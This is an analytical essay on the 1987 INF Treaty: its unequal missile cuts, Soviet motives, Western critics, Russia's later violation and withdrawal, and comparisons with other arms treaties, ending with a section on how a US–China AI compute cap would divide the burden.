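Gorbachev told the Politburo in July 1987 that including missiles like the SS-23 in the treaty would "deliver a blow" to the Pershings in West Germany. The West German air force had 72 Pershing IAs, and the United States controlled their nuclear warheads. With a range of about 780 kilometers, the missiles could reach the area around the Polish–Soviet border. The Soviet draft treaty of April 1987 covered these warheads, a demand Moscow had not made before.

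The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons, as it had with the British and French missiles. This time the Soviet side had more leverage. Once the superpowers had scrapped their own shorter-range missiles, West Germany would have been the only NATO country with any, and Bohlen and colleagues judge that its government could not have defended this politically. Reagan also appealed privately to the chancellor, Helmut Kohl. On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the superpowers carried out their agreement. In September the United States agreed to withdraw the parts of the West German missiles that held American warheads and eliminate them in the same way as those from its own missiles.

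Moscow got what it wanted, and Washington could still say that the treaty covered only American and Soviet weapons, a claim Bohlen and colleagues call a "polite fiction". The same rule left out Soviet allies' missiles. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had Soviet-type shorter-range missiles. Richter writes that these countries and West Germany destroyed theirs by their own decisions between 1991 and 2002, without inspections under the treaty.

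### The same number under different counts

The table below applies a limit of zero to five different sets of weapons. It combines the number of missiles each side destroyed with Chekov's 1991 figures for nuclear cruise missiles.

| Weapons counted | Soviet cut | US cut | Soviet cut for each US missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF missiles only | 889 | 677 | 1.3 |
| INF and shorter-range missiles, without the SS-23 | 1,607 | 846 | 1.9 |
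| All missiles banned by the treaty | 1,846 | 846 | 2.2 |
| The same, plus sea-launched cruise missiles | 1,992 | 1,196 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus air-launched cruise missiles | 2,792 | 2,896 | 1.0 |

Of these five scopes, the one the negotiators chose produced the most lopsided result. If the treaty had included sea- and air-launched cruise missiles, the United States would have had to destroy slightly more than the Soviet Union. The limit is zero in every row, but it is hard to imagine the United States accepting it in the last one.

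In the autumn of 1983, the Soviet Union and the United States each proposed a limit of 420 warheads and rejected the other's version. Andropov's limit applied to SS-20s in Europe and matched their warheads with those of Britain and France. The United States would have had no INF missiles in Europe, and the SS-20s in Asia would not have counted. The American limit applied to Soviet and American INF missiles worldwide and did not count British and French warheads. A government can accept a number under one count and reject it under another, so the limit in a compute cap would mean little until the negotiators had agreed on what to count.

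## Why the Soviet Union accepted the larger cut

Soviet officials knew how unequal the cuts would be. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes a paper that government staff wrote before Gorbachev met Reagan in October 1986, assessing an American offer of 200 INF warheads for each side. By their count, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 1,165 of its 1,363 warheads and the United States 132 of its 332. They called the offer "not equitable". Nine months later Gorbachev accepted a limit of zero, which meant giving up the other 198. According to the National Security Archive, he acknowledged the imbalance to the Politburo on 9 July 1987, but argued that even disproportionate cuts were justified if they would "clear Europe from nuclear weapons".

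Historians and former officials offer five main explanations for his decision:

- The American missiles in Europe gave NATO something to trade.
- Those missiles threatened Soviet territory, and the treaty removed them.
- Intercontinental weapons kept the Soviet Union safe without INF missiles.
- Gorbachev wanted economic relief and better relations with the West.
- He had concluded that the Soviet Union could not win the arms race.

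All five explanations could be partly true, but they have different implications for other treaties. If the Soviet Union signed because it had given up, then perhaps only a government that thinks it has lost will accept an equal limit that cuts its own forces more than the other side's.

### The missiles as something to trade

Until November 1983, the Soviet Union had some hope that protests in the host countries would stop the American missiles without Soviet concessions. Once the missiles arrived, it could get them removed only by offering something in return. Bohlen and colleagues, who include former American negotiators, doubt that the talks would have turned out as they did without the deployments. They write that Moscow eventually preferred giving up all its INF missiles to facing the American ones and having to approve them in a treaty.

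The order of events supports them, since no Soviet leader offered anything close to zero before the missiles arrived. But the effect was slow. The Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks and threatening countermeasures. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired." Gorbachev's first large concession, dropping the demand for compensation for British and French weapons, came in October 1985, almost two years after the first deployments. He offered zero in Europe a year later, at Reykjavik. More missiles arrived every year, so Soviet leaders would have had good reason to settle sooner if the missiles had been their only concern.

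The change of leader probably explains much of the delay. Savranskaya and Blanton describe a Soviet government that had dug in for a long confrontation under a series of sick and dying leaders. In his memoirs, Gorbachev criticized the diplomacy of those years as "toughness for toughness' sake".

The trade also explains some Soviet concessions better than others. The terms discussed at Reykjavik would already have removed every American INF missile from Europe, while letting the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. When Gorbachev gave up those 100 in July 1987, he got no further American missiles out of Europe in return. The concession ended the arguments over Alaska and over how to verify a limit of 100, and it pleased China and Japan. These benefits were diplomatic and had little to do with NATO's deployments.

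### The threat to Moscow

The Soviet government particularly wanted to remove the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet territory from West Germany after a very short flight. American officials put the missile's range at 1,800 kilometers, which, according to Bohlen and colleagues, would have reached about as far as the western edge of Moscow. Soviet officials put it at 2,400 kilometers, which would have put the whole city within range.

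Soviet leaders feared a "decapitation" strike, one that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev shared this fear and, while preparing for a summit, called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists, including the diplomat Jack Matlock and the CIA analyst Douglas MacEachin, thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but Soviet officials never believed them.

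American policy had given Soviet leaders some grounds for suspicion. In August 1980 newspapers reported a secret directive by President Jimmy Carter, PD-59, that called for more flexible options in a nuclear war. The reports emphasized Soviet leaders and command centers as targets. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's top adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that this would make Moscow feel more vulnerable. A Pentagon official, Andrew Marshall, later said that the aim had been to "personalize somewhat" the danger of nuclear war for Soviet decision-makers. In 1983 the United States began to deploy a fast, accurate missile that, by the Soviet estimate, could reach those decision-makers.

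Soviet offers were consistent with this fear. In October 1985 Soviet negotiators suggested that the United States might keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a limited time. In 1986 they indicated that they might accept 100 American warheads there, but only on cruise missiles. They were willing to discuss these slower missiles but wanted every Pershing II gone. The National Security Archive attributes the Soviet military's support for the treaty to the same fear, although many officers opposed including the shorter-range missiles.

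If each side's gain is measured by the threat removed from its own territory, the treaty favored the Soviet Union. The United States destroyed 677 INF missiles, nearly all of them built to strike Soviet or other Warsaw Pact targets from Europe. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles in total, but almost none of them could have hit an American city.

This fear explains why Moscow wanted the Pershing II gone, but not why it took years to offer to give up the SS-20s in exchange. The Soviet Union could have kept the Pershing II out of Europe altogether by accepting the zero option in 1982, but it refused.

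### What the Soviet Union could do without

The treaty did not limit either country's strategic forces, meaning its intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Bohlen and colleagues call these forces "strategic insurance" and argue that if Soviet strategic weapons could deter the United States, they could also deter Britain, France and China, whose arsenals were much smaller. The Soviet Union could therefore give up its INF missiles without becoming defenseless.

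The numbers make this plausible. In the papers Holloway published, Soviet staff were ready to accept a limit of 7,500 strategic warheads for each side, more than five times the number on all Soviet INF missiles. They also judged Soviet strategic forces to be technically "on a par" with American ones.

But the same staff still worried about Europe. They wrote that Britain and France together had more than 600 nuclear warheads and would double that number within ten years. They thought an attack with these weapons, even without American help, could put the Soviet Union in "a critical situation". They also calculated that if both superpowers removed all their INF missiles from Europe, NATO would have 1,269 medium-range warheads there by 1995, mostly on missiles, against about 600 Soviet ones, all on bombers.

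The staff therefore recommended a smaller cut. Each side would keep about 100 warheads in Europe, the United States would remove its Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union would keep the SS-20s it already had in Asia. The Soviet Union would have had about 585 INF warheads left. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, urged him to propose zero in Europe instead and to leave the British and French forces aside. Gorbachev rejected the draft instructions that senior military and diplomatic officials had prepared for him and adopted most of Chernyaev's suggestions.

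Strategic insurance may well have made the treaty safe enough for Gorbachev, but it does not seem to have persuaded his advisers on military matters. It also can't explain the timing, since the Soviet Union had the same insurance in 1982, when it rejected the zero option.

The large SS-20 force may also have been less valuable than it looked. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, studies by the Soviet General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that nuclear war in Europe would ruin the army's own plans. Those plans had troops advancing 150 kilometers a day, but the studies concluded that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50 and that radiation would kill most of them. More SS-20s would not have solved this problem.

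Vitaly Kataev, an official in the party's defense industry department, later said that the defense minister and a few party secretaries had decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice. The missile's designers and factories had pushed hard for it. Even Andrei Gromyko, who was foreign minister when the decision was made, called the deployment "a major error in our European policy" at a Politburo meeting on 8 October 1986, according to a Der Spiegel account quoted in National Review. If the leadership already thought the deployment was a mistake, giving up the missiles would have seemed a smaller sacrifice than the number of missiles suggests.

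### Gorbachev's plans at home and abroad

At the same Politburo meeting, Gorbachev said that the arms race was overloading the economy and that the Soviet Union could no longer treat its security as a matter of arithmetic. This broke with the usual Soviet focus on equal numbers in reductions. Chernyaev had put the idea more strongly in his diary that January. He wrote that the country had to escape the burden of the arms race to revive, and that Gorbachev saw little risk in this because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

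The INF Treaty could not have saved much money by itself. The Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles and would have to spend more money to destroy them. The economic explanation therefore depends on what Gorbachev expected to come next. He wanted a second treaty, START, that would halve both countries' strategic weapons, and he wanted to sign it before Reagan left office in January 1989. Bohlen and colleagues add that he sincerely believed reform at home required better relations abroad. An INF agreement was the quickest way to improve those relations.

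This explanation fits the dates best. The concessions began within months of Gorbachev taking office in March 1985 and came faster in 1987, as he pushed political reform at home. There is also good evidence about how he made one of the most important concessions, his February 1987 decision to stop tying an INF agreement to limits on missile defense.

On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum arguing for a separate INF agreement. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics. He thought that the right wing was running the administration and that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had badly weakened Reagan. He believed Moscow would need a major new initiative to get any arms agreement in Reagan's last two years in office. Yakovlev also worried about how Europeans would react when the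 Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a long pause, as it was about to do, and thought a new offer would soften the reaction. He addressed Soviet security only by implying that the concessions would not harm it.

The Politburo met the next day. According to the session notes, the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev complained that the Geneva talks were "coming to a dead end". Gromyko suggested separating the SS-20s from the other issues, though he admitted that this would be "a step backwards". Everyone present supported the change, including the defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, who later attacked the treaty. Gorbachev announced it on 28 February, and a chronology among the CIA's declassified documents dates the American draft treaty to four days later, 4 March.

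At Reykjavik, Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, had agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe only as part of a package that also restricted American missile defense. Gorbachev now agreed to eliminate them without that restriction, and many officers thought he was caving in to Reagan.

Gorbachev had made it harder for the military to object. In January 1986 he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with strategic cuts and the removal of INF missiles from Europe. Akhromeyev's own staff had secretly prepared the plan in 1985. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, writes that its drafters saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept it and expected mainly a propaganda success. In Grachev's view, Gorbachev managed to "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts by adopting their plan.

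Gorbachev's generals were unhappy with his proposals. He told colleagues in December 1986 that they were "hissing among themselves", according to summaries published by the National Security Archive (2006). Three weeks after he signed the treaty, party members in the General Staff's treaty department met to air their complaints about how he had negotiated it. A different Soviet leader facing the same American missiles might have listened to these objections. Gorbachev also failed to get the larger treaty he wanted from Reagan, as the two countries did not sign START until 1991.

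### Whether he had given up the race

Chris McGuire writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that by 1987 Gorbachev no longer thought the Soviet Union could afford to keep competing, particularly as American advances in missile defense and precision weapons were weakening its position. McGuire's advice on negotiating with China builds on this reading.

Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned the Politburo that if it refused to compromise on details, "We will be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength." He said the Soviet Union would lose that race because it was already at the limit of what it could do. In Der Spiegel's version of the discussion, he said the country would be "finished" if the United States forced a second arms race on it.

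However, he was warning about a new stage of the competition, which he still hoped to prevent. The Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, was Reagan's program to build defenses against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Soviet staff estimated that their country was four to five years behind in research on the space-based part, largely because its optics and small computers were worse. They thought the two sides were about level in ground-based missile defense and did not expect anyone to deploy a full space-based system before 2010. They also thought it practically impossible for such a system to stop every warhead. According to these papers, the Soviet Union was behind in one important technology but roughly equal in the weapons it already had.

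The timing also fits McGuire's explanation poorly. If fear of American technology had driven the concessions, Gorbachev should have been most willing to make them when that fear was strongest. But at Reykjavik, when he still saw SDI as a possible first-strike weapon, he refused an INF agreement that didn't limit it. By early 1987 he was much less afraid, and he agreed to a separate INF treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the change to Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who doubted that SDI could work, and to the trust built over two summits with Reagan.

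This evidence doesn't rule out McGuire's reading. Gorbachev worried about the cost of the arms race whether or not SDI worked, and if he privately thought the contest was lost, he might not have told the Politburo. Still, the evidence fits better with Gorbachev thinking the next round would be ruinous than with him thinking his country had already been beaten.

Only McGuire's explanation requires the weaker side to have given up. Two rivals can trade missiles, or remove a threat that one of them especially fears, while both expect to go on competing. Strategic insurance implies that the Soviet Union had not given up, because it could do without INF missiles only if its strategic forces still matched the American ones. The desire for economic relief is harder to classify. A government can decide that a race costs too much while it is still keeping up, but the further it falls behind, the harder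 it is to tell that decision from giving up.

The most convincing account combines several of these motives. The deployments and the fear of the Pershing II gave Moscow a reason to trade, and its strategic weapons meant it could do without the missiles it gave up. Gorbachev's wider plans explain why the deal came in 1987 and why he kept making concessions after the United States agreed in principle to remove its missiles from Europe.

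### The critics who thought NATO had paid more

Some prominent Americans thought Reagan had conceded too much. The encyclopedia article *Washington Summit* lists former president Richard Nixon, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the conservative commentator William Buckley among the treaty's critics, along with members of Reagan's own administration. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued for keeping some INF missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was the NATO leader most doubtful about extending the ban to shorter-range missiles.

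The main strategic objection was that removing INF missiles would weaken NATO's nuclear threat. NATO believed the Warsaw Pact had the stronger army in Europe, so it relied on flexible response, a strategy of threatening to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. The threat was more believable if NATO could escalate in steps. With INF missiles in Europe, the United States could strike Soviet territory without using the intercontinental missiles at home. Without the INF missiles, an American president might have to choose between accepting defeat in Europe and starting an exchange that could destroy American cities. Moscow might then doubt that the president would act at all. Bohlen and colleagues write that this concern was present from the beginning of the talks and grew in 1987 when the Soviet Union offered to ban shorter-range missiles too.

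In Moscow in February 1987, Kissinger told Akhromeyev that he opposed abolishing ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons, which Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed at Reykjavik, because the Soviet Union had superior conventional forces. Akhromeyev replied that Moscow had offered in June 1986 to cut conventional forces in Europe by 25 percent and had received no answer. Kissinger's argument applies less strongly to the INF Treaty, because it removed far fewer weapons than either of those steps would have.

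The critics would have found some support in the General Staff. Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet general and arms control expert, later said Akhromeyev had reasoned that if the Americans unexpectedly accepted the abolition plan, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. Kissinger feared the same outcome. But some Soviet planners had concluded in the 1970s that NATO's aircraft made the conventional balance less favorable to Moscow than it looked.

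There were good replies to the critics. As Bohlen and colleagues point out, the treaty returned NATO to roughly its position before 1979, with American strategic forces guaranteeing Europe's security and no modern American INF missiles there. NATO had found that position inadequate, but mainly because of the SS-20, which the treaty eliminated. NATO also kept its nuclear-capable aircraft. In 1990, with the destruction of the missiles well under way, the United States still had some 4,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, so an American president would have had plenty of options short of an intercontinental strike.

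Secretary of State George Shultz answered skeptics of nuclear disarmament with a broader argument, telling his arms control officials in January 1986 that the Soviet Union was a superpower only because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. If he was right, cutting those weapons would reduce Moscow's international standing more than Washington's. Reagan's public case was simpler. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, quote him as saying at the signing that the treaty "didn't simply codify the status quo".

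The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the count doesn't settle which side got the better deal, because the two sides' missiles did different jobs. A Soviet officer who worried mainly about a sudden attack on Moscow could still favor the treaty. An American who worried mainly about Soviet tanks could object that it removed some of the weapons NATO had to counter them, but none of the tanks.

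According to the State Department history *Milestones*, senators who worried about the future security of the United States and Europe delayed the treaty's approval. The delay was not long for such an agreement, and the Senate consented by 93 votes to 5 a little over five months after the signing.

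## How long the bargain held and why it ended

The Soviet Union completed its larger cut in May 1991, slightly ahead of schedule. After it dissolved later that year, Russia and other successor states took over its obligations, and inspections continued until 2001. The treaty stayed in force for 31 years, from June 1988 to August 2019. For about the first 17 years, no senior Russian official seems to have proposed leaving it.

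The unequal cuts were complete by the end of 1991, and neither government could recover its missiles except by building new ones. The remaining burden on each side was that it couldn't build the missiles it would have built without the ban. This burden grew for Russia as its military came to want such missiles again.

### What Russian officials said

The first reported hint of withdrawal came in early 2005, when the Russian defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about leaving the treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk's article collection *How the INF Treaty died*. Russia's complaints became public in February 2007, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Serious About INF Treaty Abrogation*. Ivanov told the Russian parliament that the treaty had been "a big mistake". Three days later President Vladimir Putin objected that the treaty barred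 Russia and the United States from having missiles that other countries were free to build.

Ivanov's list of such countries included North Korea, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported. The chief of the general staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, objected instead to planned American missile defense sites in Poland and the Czech Republic, and said Russia would inevitably withdraw if the United States went ahead with them.

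In October 2007 Putin said that Russia would leave unless the treaty became global, according to RANE (2007), a risk analysis firm. The United States and Russia issued a joint statement at the United Nations supporting a wider treaty, but no other country signed up. Bohlen and colleagues suggest this is because most of these countries regard missiles of this range as their strategic weapons. The threat then faded, and in May 2012 the chief of the Russian general staff ruled out withdrawal.

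In his 2007 complaint, Putin treated Russia and the United States as equally disadvantaged, but ten years later he criticized the original bargain. On 19 October 2017, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy conference, he called the treaty "unilateral disarmament" by the Soviet side because the United States had kept its sea- and air-launched missiles. He repeated this to the Defense Ministry's leadership on 18 December 2018, saying that "God only knows why" Soviet leaders had agreed, according to Interfax's *Putin describes INF Treaty as unilateral disarmament of USSR*.

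Putin also claimed that the Soviet Union had no sea- or air-launched missiles. Chekov's figures for 1991 contradict this, although they show the Soviet Union well behind. Gorbachev had already rejected the charge that he had disarmed alone. He replied to Ivanov in 2007 that he had inherited a missile confrontation that his predecessors had made worse by deploying the SS-20 (Gorbachev Foundation, *Ivanov wrong to say scrapping of missiles was a mistake*, 2007).

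### The violation and the withdrawal

In July 2014 the US State Department formally accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) sets out the American account. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s. Tests began in 2008, and Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016.

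Coats also explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. The exemption for sea- and air-launched missiles, which had favored the United States in 1987, made a Russian violation harder to detect. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said it took a long series of tests before the United States knew the missile was ground-launched.

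Russia denied the accusations, saying that the 9M729 missile had a maximum range of under 480 kilometers. It also made accusations of its own, particularly that American missile defense launchers in Romania, of a type the US Navy uses on ships, could fire cruise missiles from land. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to show that the 9M729 could not fly to a banned range if the United States showed that its launchers could not be converted. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile.

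President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian violation, and his administration pointed to China's growing missile arsenal, which the treaty did not cover. Both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect six months later.

Putin then promised not to deploy INF missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In December 2021 Russia proposed that neither it nor the United States place such missiles abroad, or within range of the other country on its own territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

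Little of this restraint was visible by November 2024, when Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, estimates its range at about 3,500 kilometers when it carries several warheads, which would have brought it under the treaty's ban. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its promise. According to *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (Millennium Post, 2025), the ministry cited American plans to put missiles in Germany from 2026.

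No treaty has replaced the ban. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Russian brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus, according to *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026). The same day, the Russian Foreign Ministry warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would destroy the basis for talks on strategic stability. In November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). Their agreement is a statement of intent and sets no limit on missiles.

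### Resentment, neighbors and new needs

The Russian military resented the treaty mostly because it lost the SS-23, which made up only 13 percent of the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed. Eurasia Daily Monitor reported in 2007 that the generals thought trading the SS-20 for the Pershing II was "regrettable, but fair". Closing the gap of 1,000 missiles between what the two sides destroyed would not have resolved their complaint, which was about which weapons the treaty covered.

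The long delay before Russia acted is also weak evidence against resentment as the main cause. Russia could barely pay its army in the 1990s, so it might have kept to the treaty only because it could not afford new missiles. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the military began wanting to replace its lost weapons soon after the treaty was signed.

Putin's own argument creates a bigger problem for this explanation. At Valdai he said that Russia had since built sea- and air-launched missiles and had "only balanced out the situation", according to a transcript in MEMRI's *Putin At The Valdai International Discussion Club Conclave Part II* (2017). Russia had fired such missiles from ships at targets in Syria in October 2015. If those weapons corrected the unfairness of 1987, Russia did not need the 9M729 to do so. Yet it deployed the 9M729 about a year after the strikes.

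The complaint about neighbors fits the dates better. China already had INF missiles in 1987, but India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea first tested theirs between 1989 and 1998, after the Soviet Union had signed. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor as defense secretary, Ivanov also told him privately in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China.

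But Russia could have left openly. The treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and Russia could plausibly have cited the newly armed neighbors around it. Withdrawal, however, would also have freed the United States to build the missiles the treaty banned. By developing the 9M729 in secret, Russia could have its own missile while the United States still had none. This suggests Russia still valued the treaty's limits on American missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Putin's description of the treaty as one-sided.

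Russia's later deployments haven't been aimed mainly at Asia either. An American general told Congress in 2017 that Russia had deployed the 9M729 to threaten NATO facilities, and the Oreshnik has gone to Belarus. However, there were reports in 2014 that Russia planned to base another missile, the RS-26, at Irkutsk in Siberia, within range of China but not of Europe.

New military needs explain more of this. Eurasia Daily Monitor reported that the Russian army lacked modern precision weapons for its aircraft and had used short-range ballistic missiles against towns in Chechnya in 1999 and 2000. Its new Iskander missile had a declared range of only 280 kilometers, though it could perhaps reach 500. The Congressional Research Service says Iskanders could hit Poland and the Baltic states but not all of Eastern Europe, where NATO was expanding and might assemble forces in a war. Cruise missiles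 of INF range could reach the rest.

The RS-26 supports the same explanation. In 2012 Russia tested it once to about 5,800 kilometers, far enough to count as an intercontinental missile, and then twice to about 2,050. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told the Senate in 1988 that a single test beyond 5,500 kilometers would put a missile outside the treaty. The State Department later said this might not hold if the missile carried a different load in its shorter tests. According to the US government, the Oreshnik is based on the RS-26. Russia was therefore working on two ways to get missiles of the banned range, one secret and one arguably legal.

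Missile defense looks more like a justification than a cause. The 9M729 program had probably begun before Baluyevsky's threat in 2007. The general in charge of Russia's missile forces admitted that the ten interceptors planned for Poland would not threaten those forces. The American site in Romania became operational in May 2016, months before Russia deployed the 9M729 but years after it first tested the missile.

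Overall, new military needs seem to have mattered most in Moscow. Neighbors' missiles added some urgency to those needs and gave Russia a respectable way to justify them. Resentment made the treaty easier to abandon, because few Russian officials were willing to defend it. Missiles outside the treaty probably mattered more in Washington. The United States formally ended the treaty, even though it had done better out of the original terms.

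These causes are partly connected to the bargain of 1987. A ban on ground-launched missiles is worth more to a country with oceans on either side and a large navy than to one with many armed neighbors on land. The treaty's continuing burden was therefore also unequal because of geography, and would have been even if both sides had destroyed the same number of missiles.

### Whether equal terms help a treaty last

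The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set openly unequal limits, which the INF Treaty avoided. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to three. But the higher limit did not mean a lighter burden. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships totaling about 846,000 tons, half of them still under construction. He asked Japan to scrap 17 ships totaling about 449,000 tons. The larger cut therefore fell on one of the two countries with the highest limit, whereas under the INF Treaty's equal limits it fell on the side that felt it had lost.

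In exchange for Japan's lower limit, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan. Many Japanese naval officers still regarded 60 percent of the American tonnage as dangerous and insulting, having wanted at least 70 percent. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which expired two years later.

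At a further conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. The Americans and British refused because they had to defend more than one ocean, so an equal limit would have given Japan the strongest fleet in its own waters. Japan walked out in January 1936. The ratio was easy for opponents of the treaty to attack, but it doesn't fully explain why Japan left. Japan had kept to the treaty through the 1920s, and by 1934 it had seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. A government pursuing those policies might have rejected any limit.

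The SALT I agreement of 1972 caused a similar reaction in the United States, even though its unequal limits required no American cuts. It froze the two countries' land- and submarine-based missile launchers at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The American lead in warheads offset this gap, but Senator Henry Jackson worried that the lead would disappear once the Soviet Union put several warheads on each of its larger missiles, which it began to do within a few years. Congress approved the agreement and, in an amendment by Jackson, asked that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

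Later American negotiators followed this advice. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers each, and SALT II kept equal limits in 1979. Equal limits removed one objection to the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances of approval.

| Agreement | Written limits | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
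| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Unequal | 13 years | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I agreement on missiles, 1972 | Unequal | Five years, as planned | Expired, though both sides kept observing it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Equal | Nearly 30 years | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II, 1979 | Equal | Never in force | The United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Equal | 31 years | Russian violation and American withdrawal |

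The two agreements that lasted longest had equal limits, but five cases are too few to show that this is why they lasted. SALT I was only meant to last five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, required neither side to destroy much, so it didn't test whether equal terms can last when one side has to cut far more than the other. It also ended because one party, this time the United States, wanted the weapons it prohibited.

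Equal terms may have the more modest advantage of leaving neither side with a lower number to attack. A country that accepts a lower number needs a compensating benefit, such as Japan's protection against new fortifications or the American lead in warheads. If the benefit fades, the lower number remains visible in the text. Putin had no such number to attack in the INF Treaty, so he had to argue from what it left out.

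Larger studies help only indirectly. *Bargaining over Weapons* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) examined 20 arms control negotiations, ten bilateral and ten multilateral. It distinguished procedural justice, which includes fair treatment and openness during the talks, from distributive justice, which concerns how an agreement divides benefits and burdens. Principles of distributive justice include equality and proportionality.

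In the two-party talks, procedural justice was strongly associated with effective negotiations, but half of the cases accounted for most of that association. The study found no such effect in the larger talks, where distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements. For two rivals, then, the results support fair bargaining more than equal shares. But effectiveness in this research mainly means how quickly and fully the parties reach agreement, so the results provide little evidence about whether they will still observe it decades later.

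The same researchers found that, among 16 agreements to end civil wars, those that gave equality a central place were considerably more stable, with a correlation of 0.76. But these agreements are a loose comparison for a missile treaty, because factions in one country have to go on living under a common government.

*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) studied more than 40 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010 and found that agreements lasted longer when they had a wide range of terms, including measures that help each side understand what the other is doing. Nelson attributes SALT I's short life to its focus on short-term benefits. By this standard the INF Treaty began well, with unusually intrusive inspections. The inspections ended in 2001, and Russia probably began developing the 9M729 within the next few years. Continued inspections might not have stopped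 the program, since the treaty gave inspectors access only to declared sites, but ending them removed one obstacle.

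## Who would have to cut under a mutual compute cap

The Soviet Union had to cut more under the 1987 INF Treaty because it had more missiles, but the United States has more AI compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, for the research group Forethought) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. A ceiling between the two countries' holdings would therefore make the United States cut and leave China free to build up to it. China would bear the larger burden only if the cap stopped it from growing or catching up, and even a freeze might not put the larger burden on China if it was going to fall further behind anyway.

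### How much compute each country has

Most other estimates of the American lead are a little lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to work out where chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Dan Wang gives the same ratio, about seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77 and 12 percent, or a little over six to one. The lead may be growing. The United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

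Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about how much compute China has. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Isabel Juniewicz estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country.

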